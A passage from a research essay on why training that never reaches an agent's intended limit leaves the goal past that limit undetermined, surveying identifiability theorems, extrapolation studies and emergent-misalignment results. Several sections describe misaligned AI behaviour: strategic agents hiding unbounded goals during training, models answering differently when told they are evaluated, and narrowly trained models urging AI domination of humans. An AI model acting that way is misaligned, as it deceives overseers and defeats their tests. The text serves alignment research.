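with w = 0.8 and c = 40. It has a ceiling on value instead of on the number of widgets, but it starts out as exactly the same function as the first network, because both rise to 40 at x = 50 and then go flat. On the training example, its gradient is also −40 for w and 0 for the ceiling. Training raises w to 1 in both. The first network still goes flat at 50 widgets, but the second now reaches its ceiling at 40. No data favoured 40 over 50. The bound moved because the second network's stopping point is c divided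 by w, and training had a reason to change w.

A general formula describes this side effect. If training takes a small step on an example x, the output at some other point x′ changes by approximately

Δf(x′) ≈ −η · e · ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩,

where η is the step size and e is how fast the loss rises with the output at x. The last term measures how far the two outputs depend on the same parameters. For the first network it is 100 when x and x′ are both 10, and 500 when x is 10 and x′ is 1,000. An update that raises the value of 10 widgets by 1 therefore raises the value of 1,000 widgets by 5.

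In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) derives the corresponding formula for reinforcement learning in language models. The change in a model's output on any prompt is well approximated by a sum over the training samples, each weighted by its reward and by a similar measure of shared dependence. The formula applies to a situation beyond M as it does to any other prompt, whether or not training included it.

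The overlap in real models can be large. Tomihari compared the internal vectors that two language models computed for different samples and found an average similarity of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in the other, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When such vectors overlap positively, one part of each update raises the probability of a rewarded word in every context. If the widget agent writes "continue" before each new widget, rewarding that word after 3 widgets means this part of the update also raises its probability after 300. Another part of the update is more sensitive to context and could offset this, so the formula alone does not determine whether the agent becomes more likely to stop.

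Experiments with large models confirm that training on one kind of situation can change behaviour in very different ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. The effect did not appear when the user in the training data had asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching.

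*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of narrow training shifts a model's internal activity in overlapping directions on the training prompts and on unrelated ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect in one model to a few directions that existed before the harmful training. Blocking activity along those directions throughout training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing them from the gradient left it at 26.6%. This suggests that what a model has already learned helps determine where the side effects of training appear. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes why these side effects are so broad as an open problem. None of these studies measured a bound, and their results may not carry over to a task like making 10 widgets, which doesn't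 hint at character the way insecure code does.

Side effects of training can even carry a specific trait. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a student model on the numbers alone. The share of answers in which the student named the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to more than 60%. The effect mostly required both models to have the same starting parameters. The researchers also prove that if a teacher has taken one small training step on any task, a student with the same starting parameters that imitates it on any data moves in a direction that helps with the teacher's task, except when the student's change is unrelated to the teacher's.

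Imitation may be an exception to the argument about bounds. If a teacher had learned to stop at 20 widgets, a student might pick up some of that bound by imitating the teacher on episodes of 10. This would not work for the network with separate parameters w and b. If the teacher and student differ only in b, and both values are above 10, they give exactly the same answers up to 10 widgets, so imitation would not change the student. In a large network that shares its parameters widely, teaching the bound would probably also slightly change behaviour below 10, which the student could imitate. But the teacher would still have to be given its bound, which would require experience of situations that the student never sees.

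### If the network has no bound inside it

Real networks probably contain nothing like b, and perhaps no explicit goal either. The argument does not depend on either, because a learned bound is only the point where a system would stop if nothing else stopped it.

A simple widget agent could consist only of a table that gives the probability of making another widget for each number made so far. Training adjusts the entries. In episodes of at most 10 widgets, the agent uses only the entries for 0 to 9, so training changes only those. If the other entries started at 50%, an agent with capacity for 5,000 widgets will make 10 and then, on average, 1 more. If they started at 99%, it will make about 99 more. This agent has no goal in any ordinary sense, but it does have a stopping point, which the training data did not influence.

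Unlike the table, a neural network has parameters that affect many situations at once, so it will not simply keep its starting behaviour beyond 10. Its behaviour there depends on how it generalises.

Shah and colleagues call a goal a *train goal* if it is consistent with a system's behaviour in training, and a *test goal* if it is consistent with the system's behaviour in a test. If an agent can make at most 10 widgets in training and always makes 10, "make 20 widgets and stop" and "make as many widgets as possible" are both train goals. If the agent can make 5,000 in the test, at most one of these goals can be a test goal.

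If a network breaks down after its tenth widget and does nothing coherent, that is a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization, and stopping at 10 is not evidence of restraint. A policy might also have no single stopping point. It could stop at 30 widgets when a supervisor is present and at 500 when none is, or it could stop at a random point. Training that ends at 10 widgets does not rule out any of these behaviors.

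### Missing situations and hidden goals

There is also a different argument that training exerts no pressure on an AI's goals. Suppose a system understands that it is in training and expects training to change it if it earns a low reward. Whatever it wants in the long run, it then has reason to earn a high reward now. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who examines this idea in his report *Scheming AIs*, writes that once a system behaves this way, the content of its goal no longer affects its performance in training. Training could turn a system that wants paperclips into one that wants staples without any change in reward, so the content seems free to "float around".

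A strategic agent can hide its goal even when training includes situations that would otherwise reveal it. Suppose a widget agent whose goal has no bound can make 5,000 widgets, but the reward is capped at 20. If it wants to reach deployment unchanged, it makes 20 widgets, stops, and scores 19.8, just as an agent with the intended bound would. If the agent can never make more than 10 widgets in training, both goals lead to the same behaviour without any deception. The problem of an unreached bound therefore arises even for a function with two parameters, which cannot deceive anyone.

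*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* likewise lists deliberate deception separately from other ways in which training leaves goals undetermined. In one example without deception, an AI that learns to run a factory may find influence over the employees useful and come to value it partly for its own sake. This makes no difference to how the AI runs the factory while it can get only a little influence, but it changes what the AI does if it later has the chance to gain much more.

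In the strategic case, too, a goal can change even when training puts no pressure on it. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for a fortune to give away, while a machine adjusts his brain to make him better at stacking. He might well end up loving bricks, because the machine cannot easily improve his skills without changing his values. Carlsmith adds that strategic systems spend effort thinking about training and looking for chances to defect. If this lowers their reward, training would put some selection pressure against them.

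If an agent isn't strategic, designers can supply the missing situations and reward it for stopping at 20. If the agent is strategic, this may change only its behavior while it believes training can still modify it. The same system could have both problems in turn. While it is weak, it may have no way to reach the bound, and by the time it is capable enough to exceed 20 widgets, it may also be capable enough to see why it should not do so in training.

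## What theorems on inferring goals say about unreached limits

Computer scientists have proved many theorems about inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. In these theorems, the agent already has a goal, and an observer tries to work out what it is. Training differs because the learner's goal does not exist yet, and the training signal may or may not produce one with the intended bound.

The two problems are connected because training scores an agent only on what it does. Suppose several goals would lead to the same behaviour in training. An observer cannot tell which of them the agent has, and an agent with any of them earns the same score. The observer's list of possible explanations is therefore also a list of goals that the score cannot separate. (The updates may still differ a little, since they also depend on the network's parameters.)

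Negative results carry over to training for this reason, but positive results may not. Even when the data would let an ideal reasoner deduce the bound, gradient descent may produce a network without it, because gradient descent adjusts parameters and does not search for the goal that best explains the data. An observer can also inspect the finished network or wait to see what it does in deployment, which training cannot do.

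### One environment, then several

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from behaviour. According to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the first formal treatment was Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). It describes every reward function that would make a given behaviour optimal. In the basic version, the environment has finitely many states, each state pays a reward on arrival, and the observer knows what the agent does in every state. The behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every alternative action a,

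(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the rewards of the states. P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states under the agent's usual choices, and P_a contains the same probabilities under action a. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and I is the identity matrix. The inequality means the agent never gains by taking a different action once and then returning to its usual behaviour.

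The inequality multiplies each state's reward by how much more the agent's usual choice leads to that state than the alternative does. In widget training, no choice leads to a state with 11 or more widgets, so the rewards of those states are multiplied by zero and can be anything.

Ng and Russell call this abundance of solutions *degeneracy*. One solution is a reward of zero everywhere, since an agent that cares about nothing has no reason to act differently. They suggest choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The standard version, restated in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), also subtracts a penalty for large rewards, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. In the widget example, a reward for the eleventh widget would add to the penalty without widening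 the margin. An observer using this rule therefore concludes that widgets past the tenth are worth nothing to the agent, even if the agent's goal has no bound.

Amin and Singh distinguish this ambiguity from a harmless kind. Multiplying all rewards by 100, or adding 5 to each, never changes what an agent does in any environment, so nobody needs to know which version is the true one. Two rewards can also lead to the same behavior in the environments observed so far but different behavior in others. The ambiguity about the bound is of this kind, and an experimenter can remove it by choosing the right environments.

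Amin and Singh prove that if the experimenter can arrange any transitions between states, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Their procedure starts with a tournament in which the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent choose between staying in one and moving to the other. One experiment tests all the pairs and eliminates half the candidates. Once the best and worst states are known, the experimenter offers a choice between each remaining state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent.

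We can treat each of the widget agent's possible outputs, from 0 to 5,000, as a state whose reward is the value of that output. The tournament among these 5,001 states takes 13 rounds. The winner is 20 if the agent has the intended bound, 1,000 if it has the loose one and 5,000 if it has none. When the experimenter can offer only 0 to 10 widgets, the winner is 10 in all three cases.

Amin and Singh regard complete control over the environment as unrealistic. An experimenter with a limited set of environments can at best try them all. In their simulations, the experimenter could only put up walls in a 10 × 10 grid where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single arrangement of walls, even the best method they tried was off by more than 5 on the reward of some square. Trying more arrangements can reveal how the agent ranks the squares in the grid, but nothing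 about squares outside it.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents that choose partly at random. They show that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity. Changing the discount factor would not help with the widget agent, because a more patient agent still cannot make an eleventh widget. Raising the capacity to 15 would not help much either, because it would rule out bounds between 10 and 15 but would not distinguish a bound of 20 from one of 1,000.

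### Agents that make mistakes

These results assume that the agent chooses well, or at least that the observer knows how its choices depart from the best ones. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It divides an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's skills and errors. Even if the observer knows everything the agent would do in its environment, that behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward is.

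Choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward does not reliably solve this. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. They prove that some absurd pairs are always close to the simplest, given a programming language in which a few basic operations are short. In one such pair, the planner ignores the reward and the reward is zero. In another, the planner chooses the largest immediate reward, and the agent is rewarded for whatever it was going to do anyway. Every sensible pair also has a counterpart of about the same complexity, with the opposite reward and a planner that pursues the opposite of its reward. They argue, but do not prove, that the pairs people would find sensible are more complex than the absurd ones.

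Suppose an agent that can make 5,000 widgets stops at 20. It may be competent and have a goal bounded at 20, or it may have an unbounded goal and a fault that always halts it after 20 widgets. Amin and Singh's tournament would produce the same result in both cases if the fault also made the agent choose 20 over any larger number.

The difference between the two agents has no practical effect as long as they behave identically everywhere, but it matters once someone changes the planner. Repairing the fault, or giving the agent a better memory, could lead the unbounded agent to make 5,000 widgets while the bounded one still stops at 20. Training with capacity for 5,000 would not favor the bounded agent either, since it would reward both equally. A system that stops in the right place during training may stop somewhere else after an upgrade.

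Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about the planner or the reward that they cannot get from behaviour. For people, such assumptions are hard to state precisely. Skalse and Abate consider it unrealistic to expect a completely accurate model of how human preferences produce behaviour. Engineers have one advantage with an AI system: they can examine and modify its planning mechanism, if they can find it.

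### What each kind of data leaves free

People also infer rewards from data other than an agent's actions. Skalse and colleagues work out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward, even in unlimited amounts. They describe a data source as a function f that takes a reward function R and returns the data f(R). If f(R₁) = f(R₂), anything computed from the data is the same for R₁ and R₂.

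An observer's conclusion depends only on the data, and so does a trained network once the starting parameters and random numbers are fixed. If training never reaches a cap on the reward, the data are the same with or without the cap, so no training algorithm can recover it.

The table shows what four of their results imply about rewards that are never given in training. A step is *reachable* if some episode can get to it from a normal start. It is *possible* if the environment allows it from the state where it begins, even if no episode can reach that state.

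| Data | Rewards the data leave completely free |
|---|---|
| Exact total reward of each full episode | Those of unreachable steps |
| Actions of an agent that chooses with some randomness | Those of unreachable steps |
| Noisy human comparisons of full episodes | Those of unreachable steps |
| Noisy human comparisons of fragments of episodes | Those of impossible steps only |

The last row is an exception that matters for bounds. If training stops at 10 widgets only because the episode ends, the step from 24 widgets to 25 is unreachable but possible. People could compare a clip of the machine making the 25th widget with one of it standing idle. Enough comparisons would show that the 25th widget is worth nothing to them, and a reward function learned from them would contain the bound. If the machine cannot make more than 10 widgets at all, the step is impossible and the comparisons do not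 determine its reward.

An observer who learns the right reward function has identified the goal, but still has to train an agent to pursue it. An agent trained on that reward in episodes of 10 widgets never encounters the bound, even though its designers have described the bound correctly. The agent receives the total reward of each episode, so the first row of the table applies to it.

Combining the three sources in the other rows does not resolve the ambiguity, because they all leave the same rewards undetermined. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining sources helps when each resolves an ambiguity that the other leaves, but they find that most sources have similar ambiguities in a fixed environment. They suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

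Whether the ambiguity does harm depends on how the learned reward is used. Choosing the wrong reward function does no harm in episodes of 10 widgets, but it can matter a great deal when there is capacity for 5,000. Skalse and colleagues note that nothing can be guaranteed when the two environments have very different reachable states, and that the learned reward then depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

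They also prove that much smaller changes can stop a learned goal from transferring. Suppose 90% of widgets are sound and 10% defective, and we can infer from the agent's behaviour only that an attempt is worth 0.9 on average. Sound widgets could then be worth 1 and defective ones 0, or sound ones 0 and defective ones 9. If a worn machine later makes half the widgets defective, an attempt is worth 0.5 under the first set of values and 4.5 under the second. The agent has not exceeded any earlier amount, so staying within the amounts reached in training does not guarantee that a learned goal will transfer.

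### Limits stated as rules

The designers' limit may be a constraint on the agent instead of a ceiling on value. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a constraint can enlarge the set of rewards that would explain an expert's behaviour when the expert is right at the limit, but adds nothing to that set when the expert has room to spare. The same rewards explain an expert who makes 10 widgets whether a rule forbids making more than 20, forbids making more than 1,000, or does not exist.

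Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's second main theorem is about transfer. An observer recovers a set of rewards from one environment with known constraints, and wants every reward in the set to recommend the same behaviour after small changes to how the environment works and under any constraints, including none. They prove that this happens only if every reward in the set equals the expert's true reward plus a constant. A reward capped at 20 and an uncapped one are equal up to 20 widgets, but the gap between them grows with each additional widget, so they do not differ by a constant. A set that contains both therefore cannot transfer to an environment with capacity for 5,000.

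The researchers also prove that when any reward function is allowed, observing one expert in one environment with more than one state is never enough to determine the reward. If the reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of a few known features, the data can determine it exactly, provided the features meet a certain condition. For example, an observer could assume that reward is proportional to the number of widgets. The data might then determine the value per widget, and the observer would confidently predict an output of 5,000. But the assumption had ruled out every bounded goal before the observer saw any data.

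In *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, the observer knows the reward and infers only the constraints (e.g., Malik et al., 2021, as described by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour). The observer usually chooses the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. Without a preference like this, the observer could explain the data best by forbidding everything the demonstrators never did.

Suppose the observer uses a common model of noisy choice, in which the probability of making x widgets is proportional to exp(0.99x) among the allowed outputs.

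| Capacity | Observed output | Probability with a rule against more than 20 | Probability without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 63% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 20 | 63% | practically zero |

In the second row, the observer needs the rule to explain why the agent stopped. In the first row, the rule makes no difference to the probability of the data, so the convention removes it. The demonstrators might have refused to make a 21st widget, but they never had the opportunity to show it. If engineers then give a new system only the inferred constraints, it has no limit at 20.

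The opposite convention would keep every rule consistent with the data, including one against an eleventh widget. That might be safer, but the data don't support it any better, and it would make the system useless for any larger job.

### Predicting behaviour after a change

An observer who only wants to rule out dangerous actions may not need to know the agent's goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask when this is possible. Their agent has an internal model of cause and effect and picks the action with the highest expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's actions in training. The observer sees the actions, the circumstances and the utilities, but not the model.

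Several models can fit the same training data but make different predictions once the world changes. Bellot and colleagues give the example of an AI system that recommends treatments and has learned exactly how well each one works. The system is then used for patients who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. The training data included patients with that blood pressure, but other factors may have caused both their blood pressure and their recovery. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit all the training data but lead to opposite recommendations once the drug is added.

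Their first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out an action. In the simplest case, the observer has no further information about the circumstances, and the new condition held in a fraction q of training, whichever action the agent took. The theorem then reduces to a comparison of two actions. The observer can rule out the worse one only if the other's average utility under that condition was higher by more than

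(1 − q)/q.

If the condition held in 80% of training, the difference must exceed 0.25. If it held in 50%, the difference must exceed 1, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. A condition that held in half of training or less therefore rules out nothing in this simple case. For the widget agent, the new condition is having capacity for 5,000, and q is zero or close to it.

The requirement is strict because it has to hold for every causal model that fits the data. Knowing something about the causes can relax it. If the designers had varied the capacity at random during training, for example, the observer would know that no hidden factor influenced both the capacity and the results. Experience in several environments also narrows the range of possible behaviour. But if the agent knows only that the environment has changed, and not how, the observer can never rule out any action.

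These theorems assume that the observer can measure the agent's utility, but when a goal's limits are never reached, the goal itself is uncertain. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that pursues a proxy for the measured utility. In the medical example, they calculate the agent's lowest possible preference for one treatment over the other, on a scale from −1 to 1. This minimum is −0.4 if the agent pursues the measured utility. It falls to −0.64 if the proxy is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases where the measured utility is, and to −1 if the observer knows nothing about how the two are related.

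For an agent with a proxy, the minimum is α · P − 1, where α is the minimum rate of agreement between the proxy and the measured utility, and P is the probability, in training, that the new condition held and the outcome was good. If the condition never held in training, P is zero and the minimum is −1, even when α is 1. As far as this calculation shows, an agent whose goal matched the designers' reward perfectly throughout training could still strongly prefer either option when it has capacity for 5,000 widgets.

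### Passing a finite set of tests

Developers often test a system after training, and Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies the same reasoning to such tests. In his theorem, each hypothesis about the system specifies how it would respond to every possible history of interaction. He makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees behaviour on only a finite set of histories.
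- The system's behaviour may depend on signals that it is being tested.
- Two different hypotheses agree on all the tested histories and disagree on some others.

It follows that no test restricted to those histories can distinguish the two hypotheses. If the system would choose every action with the same probability under both, then every test result is equally probable under both. Passing the tests shows only that the system belongs to the class of systems that pass them, and repeating the same tests does not make that class smaller.

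The proof relies mainly on the third assumption and does not require the system to recognise tests. A widget agent tested with capacity for 10 widgets satisfies the first and third assumptions even if it has no concept of a test. Recognising tests matters for a separate problem, which is that a strategic system could hide an unbounded goal even when tested with capacity for 5,000.

Santos-Grueiro also proves that a system's behaviour can differ between testing and deployment only to the extent that the system receives information about which one it is in, which gives evaluators a reason to make tests realistic. But a limit on capacity also provides this information. If every test allows 10 widgets and deployment allows 5,000, capacity alone distinguishes the two perfectly, and the theorem puts no useful bound on how much the behaviour can change.

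To show that a real language model can satisfy the assumptions, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to give one fixed answer when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment, which it did without error on new questions. An evaluator who used only the evaluation instructions would never have seen the second answer. When he reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the model usually failed to give the right answer, and often gave neither. The experiment shows that one network can contain both behaviours, which few people would doubt, but it is weak evidence about unreached bounds. He trained the second behaviour directly, whereas nobody trains a widget agent on what to do after its tenth widget.

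### What the theorems leave open

All these theorems describe the set of goals or behaviours that fit the data. They do not assign probabilities to its members, so they do not show that an unbounded goal is more probable than the intended one.

An observer can break the tie with an explicit rule, but the rules in this section give very different answers from the same ten widgets. Penalising large rewards gives a bound of 10, choosing the smallest set of constraints gives no bound, and neither gives 20. Training a neural network by gradient descent also produces one way of behaving past the tenth widget, but nobody wrote down the rule that selects it. Finding out what that rule favours requires evidence about how networks generalise.

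## How neural networks continue a pattern beyond their training data

A training method can determine the bound even when the data do not, and small technical choices can make it do so in opposite ways. We can see this by training the network from the gradient calculation, f(x) = w · min(x, b), with *weight decay*. This common technique shrinks a network's parameters slightly at every training step, because networks with smaller parameters often generalise better.

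### The same function with opposite bounds

Suppose the network has learned w = 1 from examples of 1 to 10 widgets, and its bound b is 50. For simplicity, w stays fixed and the decay applies only to b, shrinking it by 0.1% per step. The data push b up only when it is below 10, so decay takes it from 50 to 10 in about 1,600 steps. With a step size of 0.05, b then settles at 9.9, where the push from the data balances the decay.

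The same function can be written with c = 1/b, so that f(x) = w · min(x, 1/c). A bound of 50 means c = 0.02. Shrinking c raises the bound without changing the fit to the training data, because those data never reach the bound.

| Training steps | Bound if decay acts on b | Bound if decay acts on c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,600 | 10.1 | 248 |
| 3,000 | 9.9 | 1,006 |
| 4,600 | 9.9 | 4,986 |

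With capacity for 5,000 widgets, the first agent would stop at about 10 and the second would make nearly 5,000, even though both started as the same function, trained on the same data and had the same rate of decay. In a third version, b = 20 + d, decay would shrink d to zero and leave exactly the intended bound. But that works only because the designers wrote the number 20 into the network.

*Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2025) analyses the general problem that weight decay acts on the parameters and only indirectly on the function they express. For example, if a network expresses a number x as the product of two parameters u and v, the smallest possible value of u² + v² is 2|x|, so a penalty on the squares of the parameters becomes a penalty on |x|, which tends to set many such numbers to exactly zero. The paper also finds that some effects of decay last after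 engineers switch it off. In the widget network, a bound that decay has raised to 5,000 would stay there.

The format of the inputs can matter just as much. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained two identical networks to predict sin(x) for x between −π and π. One received x, and the other received sin x and cos x. Both had errors of about 0.3% on the training range. Between π and 3π, the first network's error was 156% and the second's was still 0.3%. The second network had an easy task because one of its inputs was the answer, but its error on the training range didn't reveal this advantage.

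An agent that makes widgets could receive its output as a share of its capacity or as a count. If it receives a share, 5,000 out of 5,000 is the same input as the 10 out of 10 it saw in training, so it may well continue to fill its capacity. A count of 5,000, however, is far from anything it saw in training.

### Continuing in a straight line

Researchers have to test how real networks behave beyond their training data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied networks made of *ReLU* units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces joined at kinks.

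Their main theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks that are infinitely wide and trained in tiny steps to minimise squared error. Along any line outwards from the origin, the network's output approaches a straight line. The difference between its slope and that line's slope shrinks at least as fast as one over the distance from the origin.

In experiments, ordinary networks of various depths and widths were trained on curved functions. Their predictions became straight almost immediately outside the training range, and straight lines fitted to those predictions always had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The networks therefore failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but they continued linear ones well if the training data covered all directions from the origin.

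If a network has learned that value rises steadily up to 10 widgets, continuing in a straight line at the same slope would mean that more widgets are always better. The theorem does not guarantee that value keeps rising, because the final slope could be zero. Xu and colleagues' condition for recovering a linear function exactly is not met either, because it requires data on both sides of zero and the number of widgets cannot be negative. But a network whose output becomes a straight line just past 10 is unlikely to keep rising to 20 and then bend.

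A ReLU network can represent a bound such as min(x, 20), which equals x − max(0, x − 20) and needs only one kink. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, distinguish what a network can represent from what its data determine. A ReLU network trained on |x| around zero can continue it correctly to any distance, because the training data include the only kink. A network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth does not produce the other 47. Similarly, when training ends at 10 widgets, the data do not include the kink at 20, so they do not determine the bound.

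Many current networks use smoother units, and Rocha and colleagues measured how these units change the result. They trained small networks on x² between −3 and 3, where x² is at most 9.

- With ReLU units, the output continued at roughly the slope it had at the edge of the data.
- With sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, the output flattened near 20 on one side and near 23 on the other.
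- With GELU units, which are common in language models, it kept growing on both sides.

Of 15 GELU networks with 4 to 128 units, 14 grew without limit in both directions, even though a single GELU unit rises on one side and is flat on the other. In a network of 64 units, 34 rose to the right and 30 to the left, so each group dominated the output on its own side. The target's shape contributed to this mix, since a U-shaped curve generally requires units of both kinds. The widget agent's output can only grow in one direction, so only the right-hand side matters for its bound.

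The sigmoid network's output had a ceiling that nobody chose, at more than twice the highest value in the data. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) includes a proposition that such networks approach a constant near the border of the training data, but this network's output rose a long way before leveling off. Xu and colleagues likewise found that networks with saturating tanh units could continue a tanh curve only if the training range was wide enough.

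### Drifting back to a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found a different pattern in networks that take images or text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions often drifted towards a constant. This constant was usually close to the best prediction possible without using the input, such as the average label.

They tested this on eight datasets, with changes such as added noise and sketches in place of photographs. To measure how unfamiliar the new inputs were, they trained a small model to tell them apart from the training inputs. Its score ranged from 0.5, when it could not tell them apart, to 1, when it always could. As this score rose, the tested networks' predictions moved closer to the constant. The pattern held for three kinds of loss and for both convolutional networks and transformers, though there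 were exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to fool the network.

Their explanation is that each layer of a trained network responds mainly to the few directions of internal activity that training inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs produce activity partly outside those directions, so the signal weakens from layer to layer. The remaining output comes mostly from the *biases*, constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks they examined, the biases alone gave an output close to the best constant. They also proved parts of this account for simplified ReLU networks.

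For a network that predicts value, this drift would look like a bound. The average value across training examples of 1 to 10 widgets is 5.5. If the network assigned 5.5 to 5,000 widgets and 10 to 10 widgets, an agent choosing by these predictions would prefer to make 10. The agent would stop near the edge of its training data, short of the intended 20.

For a network that chooses actions directly, the same drift could have the opposite effect. If the right action at every step of training was "make another widget", the best constant output is also "make another widget", and an agent that fell back on it would never stop making widgets.

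Kang and colleagues found a similar contrast in an image-labelling task that gave a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. One network predicted the reward for each option, and the agent chose the option with the highest prediction. On average, choosing any particular label scored −3.5, so the agent abstained more often as the images became noisier. Another network predicted the label directly and almost never abstained. Both performed about equally well on familiar images.

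### Why both patterns occur

The two findings concern different ways of leaving the training data. Xu and colleagues moved straight outwards from the origin, which makes the input larger, while Kang and colleagues mostly changed the kind of input. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so going further in a familiar direction strengthens the signal. The mechanism Kang and colleagues describe weakens the signal when the input moves in an unfamiliar direction. Their theoretical analysis also assumes a fixed maximum input size, so it doesn't cover inputs that grow without limit.

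Whether a network's output can grow without limit also depends on its architecture. Rocha and colleagues point out that it cannot in networks that output probabilities, or in some networks that rescale their internal signals. They expect unlimited growth in networks that predict an unrestricted number without such rescaling. They add that falling back on a constant may be more dangerous in some respects, because a plausible, middling answer arouses less suspicion than an absurdly large one.

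*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that infinitely wide ReLU networks without layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a layer's signals to a fixed size, can produce outputs of unlimited size after training on some datasets. With a single normalised layer, the average output over random starting parameters stays bounded whatever the training data. In the paper's tests on a sine curve, a straight line and a quadratic, plain networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while normalised ones soon levelled off.

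Fitting the training data perfectly does not guarantee that a normalised network's outputs stay bounded. Some normalised networks provably achieve the lowest possible training loss and still produce arbitrarily large outputs. The guarantee of bounded outputs depends on starting from random parameters and training by gradient descent, so it comes from inductive bias.

### Ceilings in transformers

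Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, usually normalise their signals just before producing an output. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, prove that this limits the maximum size of any number that a continuous function can compute from the final signal. They trained small transformers to infer polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1 from examples in the prompt. For straight lines, the average squared error was 0.000009 on coefficients from the training range, 0.04 when the range was twice as wide and 27 when it was ten times as wide. Ordinary least squares, a standard statistical method, stayed exact throughout.

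As the correct answers grew, the predictions levelled off at fixed values. An earlier study of linear functions, *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024), linked these limits to the largest and smallest values in the model's training data. The limits also depended on the model's size, and were about ±13.7 for a larger model and ±12 for a smaller one trained on the same distribution.

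Naim and colleagues then trained a transformer without the final normalisation. Its predictions had no hard ceiling, but they still grew more slowly than the correct answers, and its error at the widest range was 36, slightly worse than before. Normalisation therefore explains the ceiling but not all of the failure to continue the pattern.

Better extrapolation would not necessarily help with bounds. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) illustrates its method with a cannon and test shots at speeds from 30 to 60. For a shot at 65, a standard network's predictions level off, so it predicts too short a distance. The paper's method learns how trajectories change with speed, and it predicts the shot correctly by applying a change of +5 to the known shot at 60. This works because the cannonball trend continues past 60. A widget agent that learned the value of an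 extra widget in the same way might apply it to the 21st widget too, even though its designers want the trend to stop.

### When an agent chooses by a learned value

Even if a network's output has a ceiling, the predicted value may still be rising towards it, so the ceiling alone does not bound the goal.

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) studies agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. A network estimates the long-run reward of each action, and the agent can choose the action with the highest estimate. In four datasets of simulated control tasks, the recorded actions averaged 62% to 84% of the largest possible size, while the actions with the highest estimates averaged 95% to 99%. Adding layer normalisation, which limits how high the estimates can go, barely changed this result.

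Extrapolation errors matter more when an agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value, because an estimate that rises in just one unexplored direction can determine the choice. The researchers reduced this problem partly by training the network to assign very low values to impossible actions, 100 to 1,000 times beyond the permitted range. The estimates then tended to decrease beyond the data. Designers can therefore use invented examples to influence how a network extrapolates, if they know which way the estimates should go. However, these experiments concern the size of individual actions, not how much of something an agent wants in total.

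Language models often learn from a *reward model*, a network trained on human preferences to score responses. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds that can use the same language model, data and loss. An *explicit* reward model computes a score from the language model's internal representation of the response. An *implicit* one computes it from how much more or less probable training has made the response.

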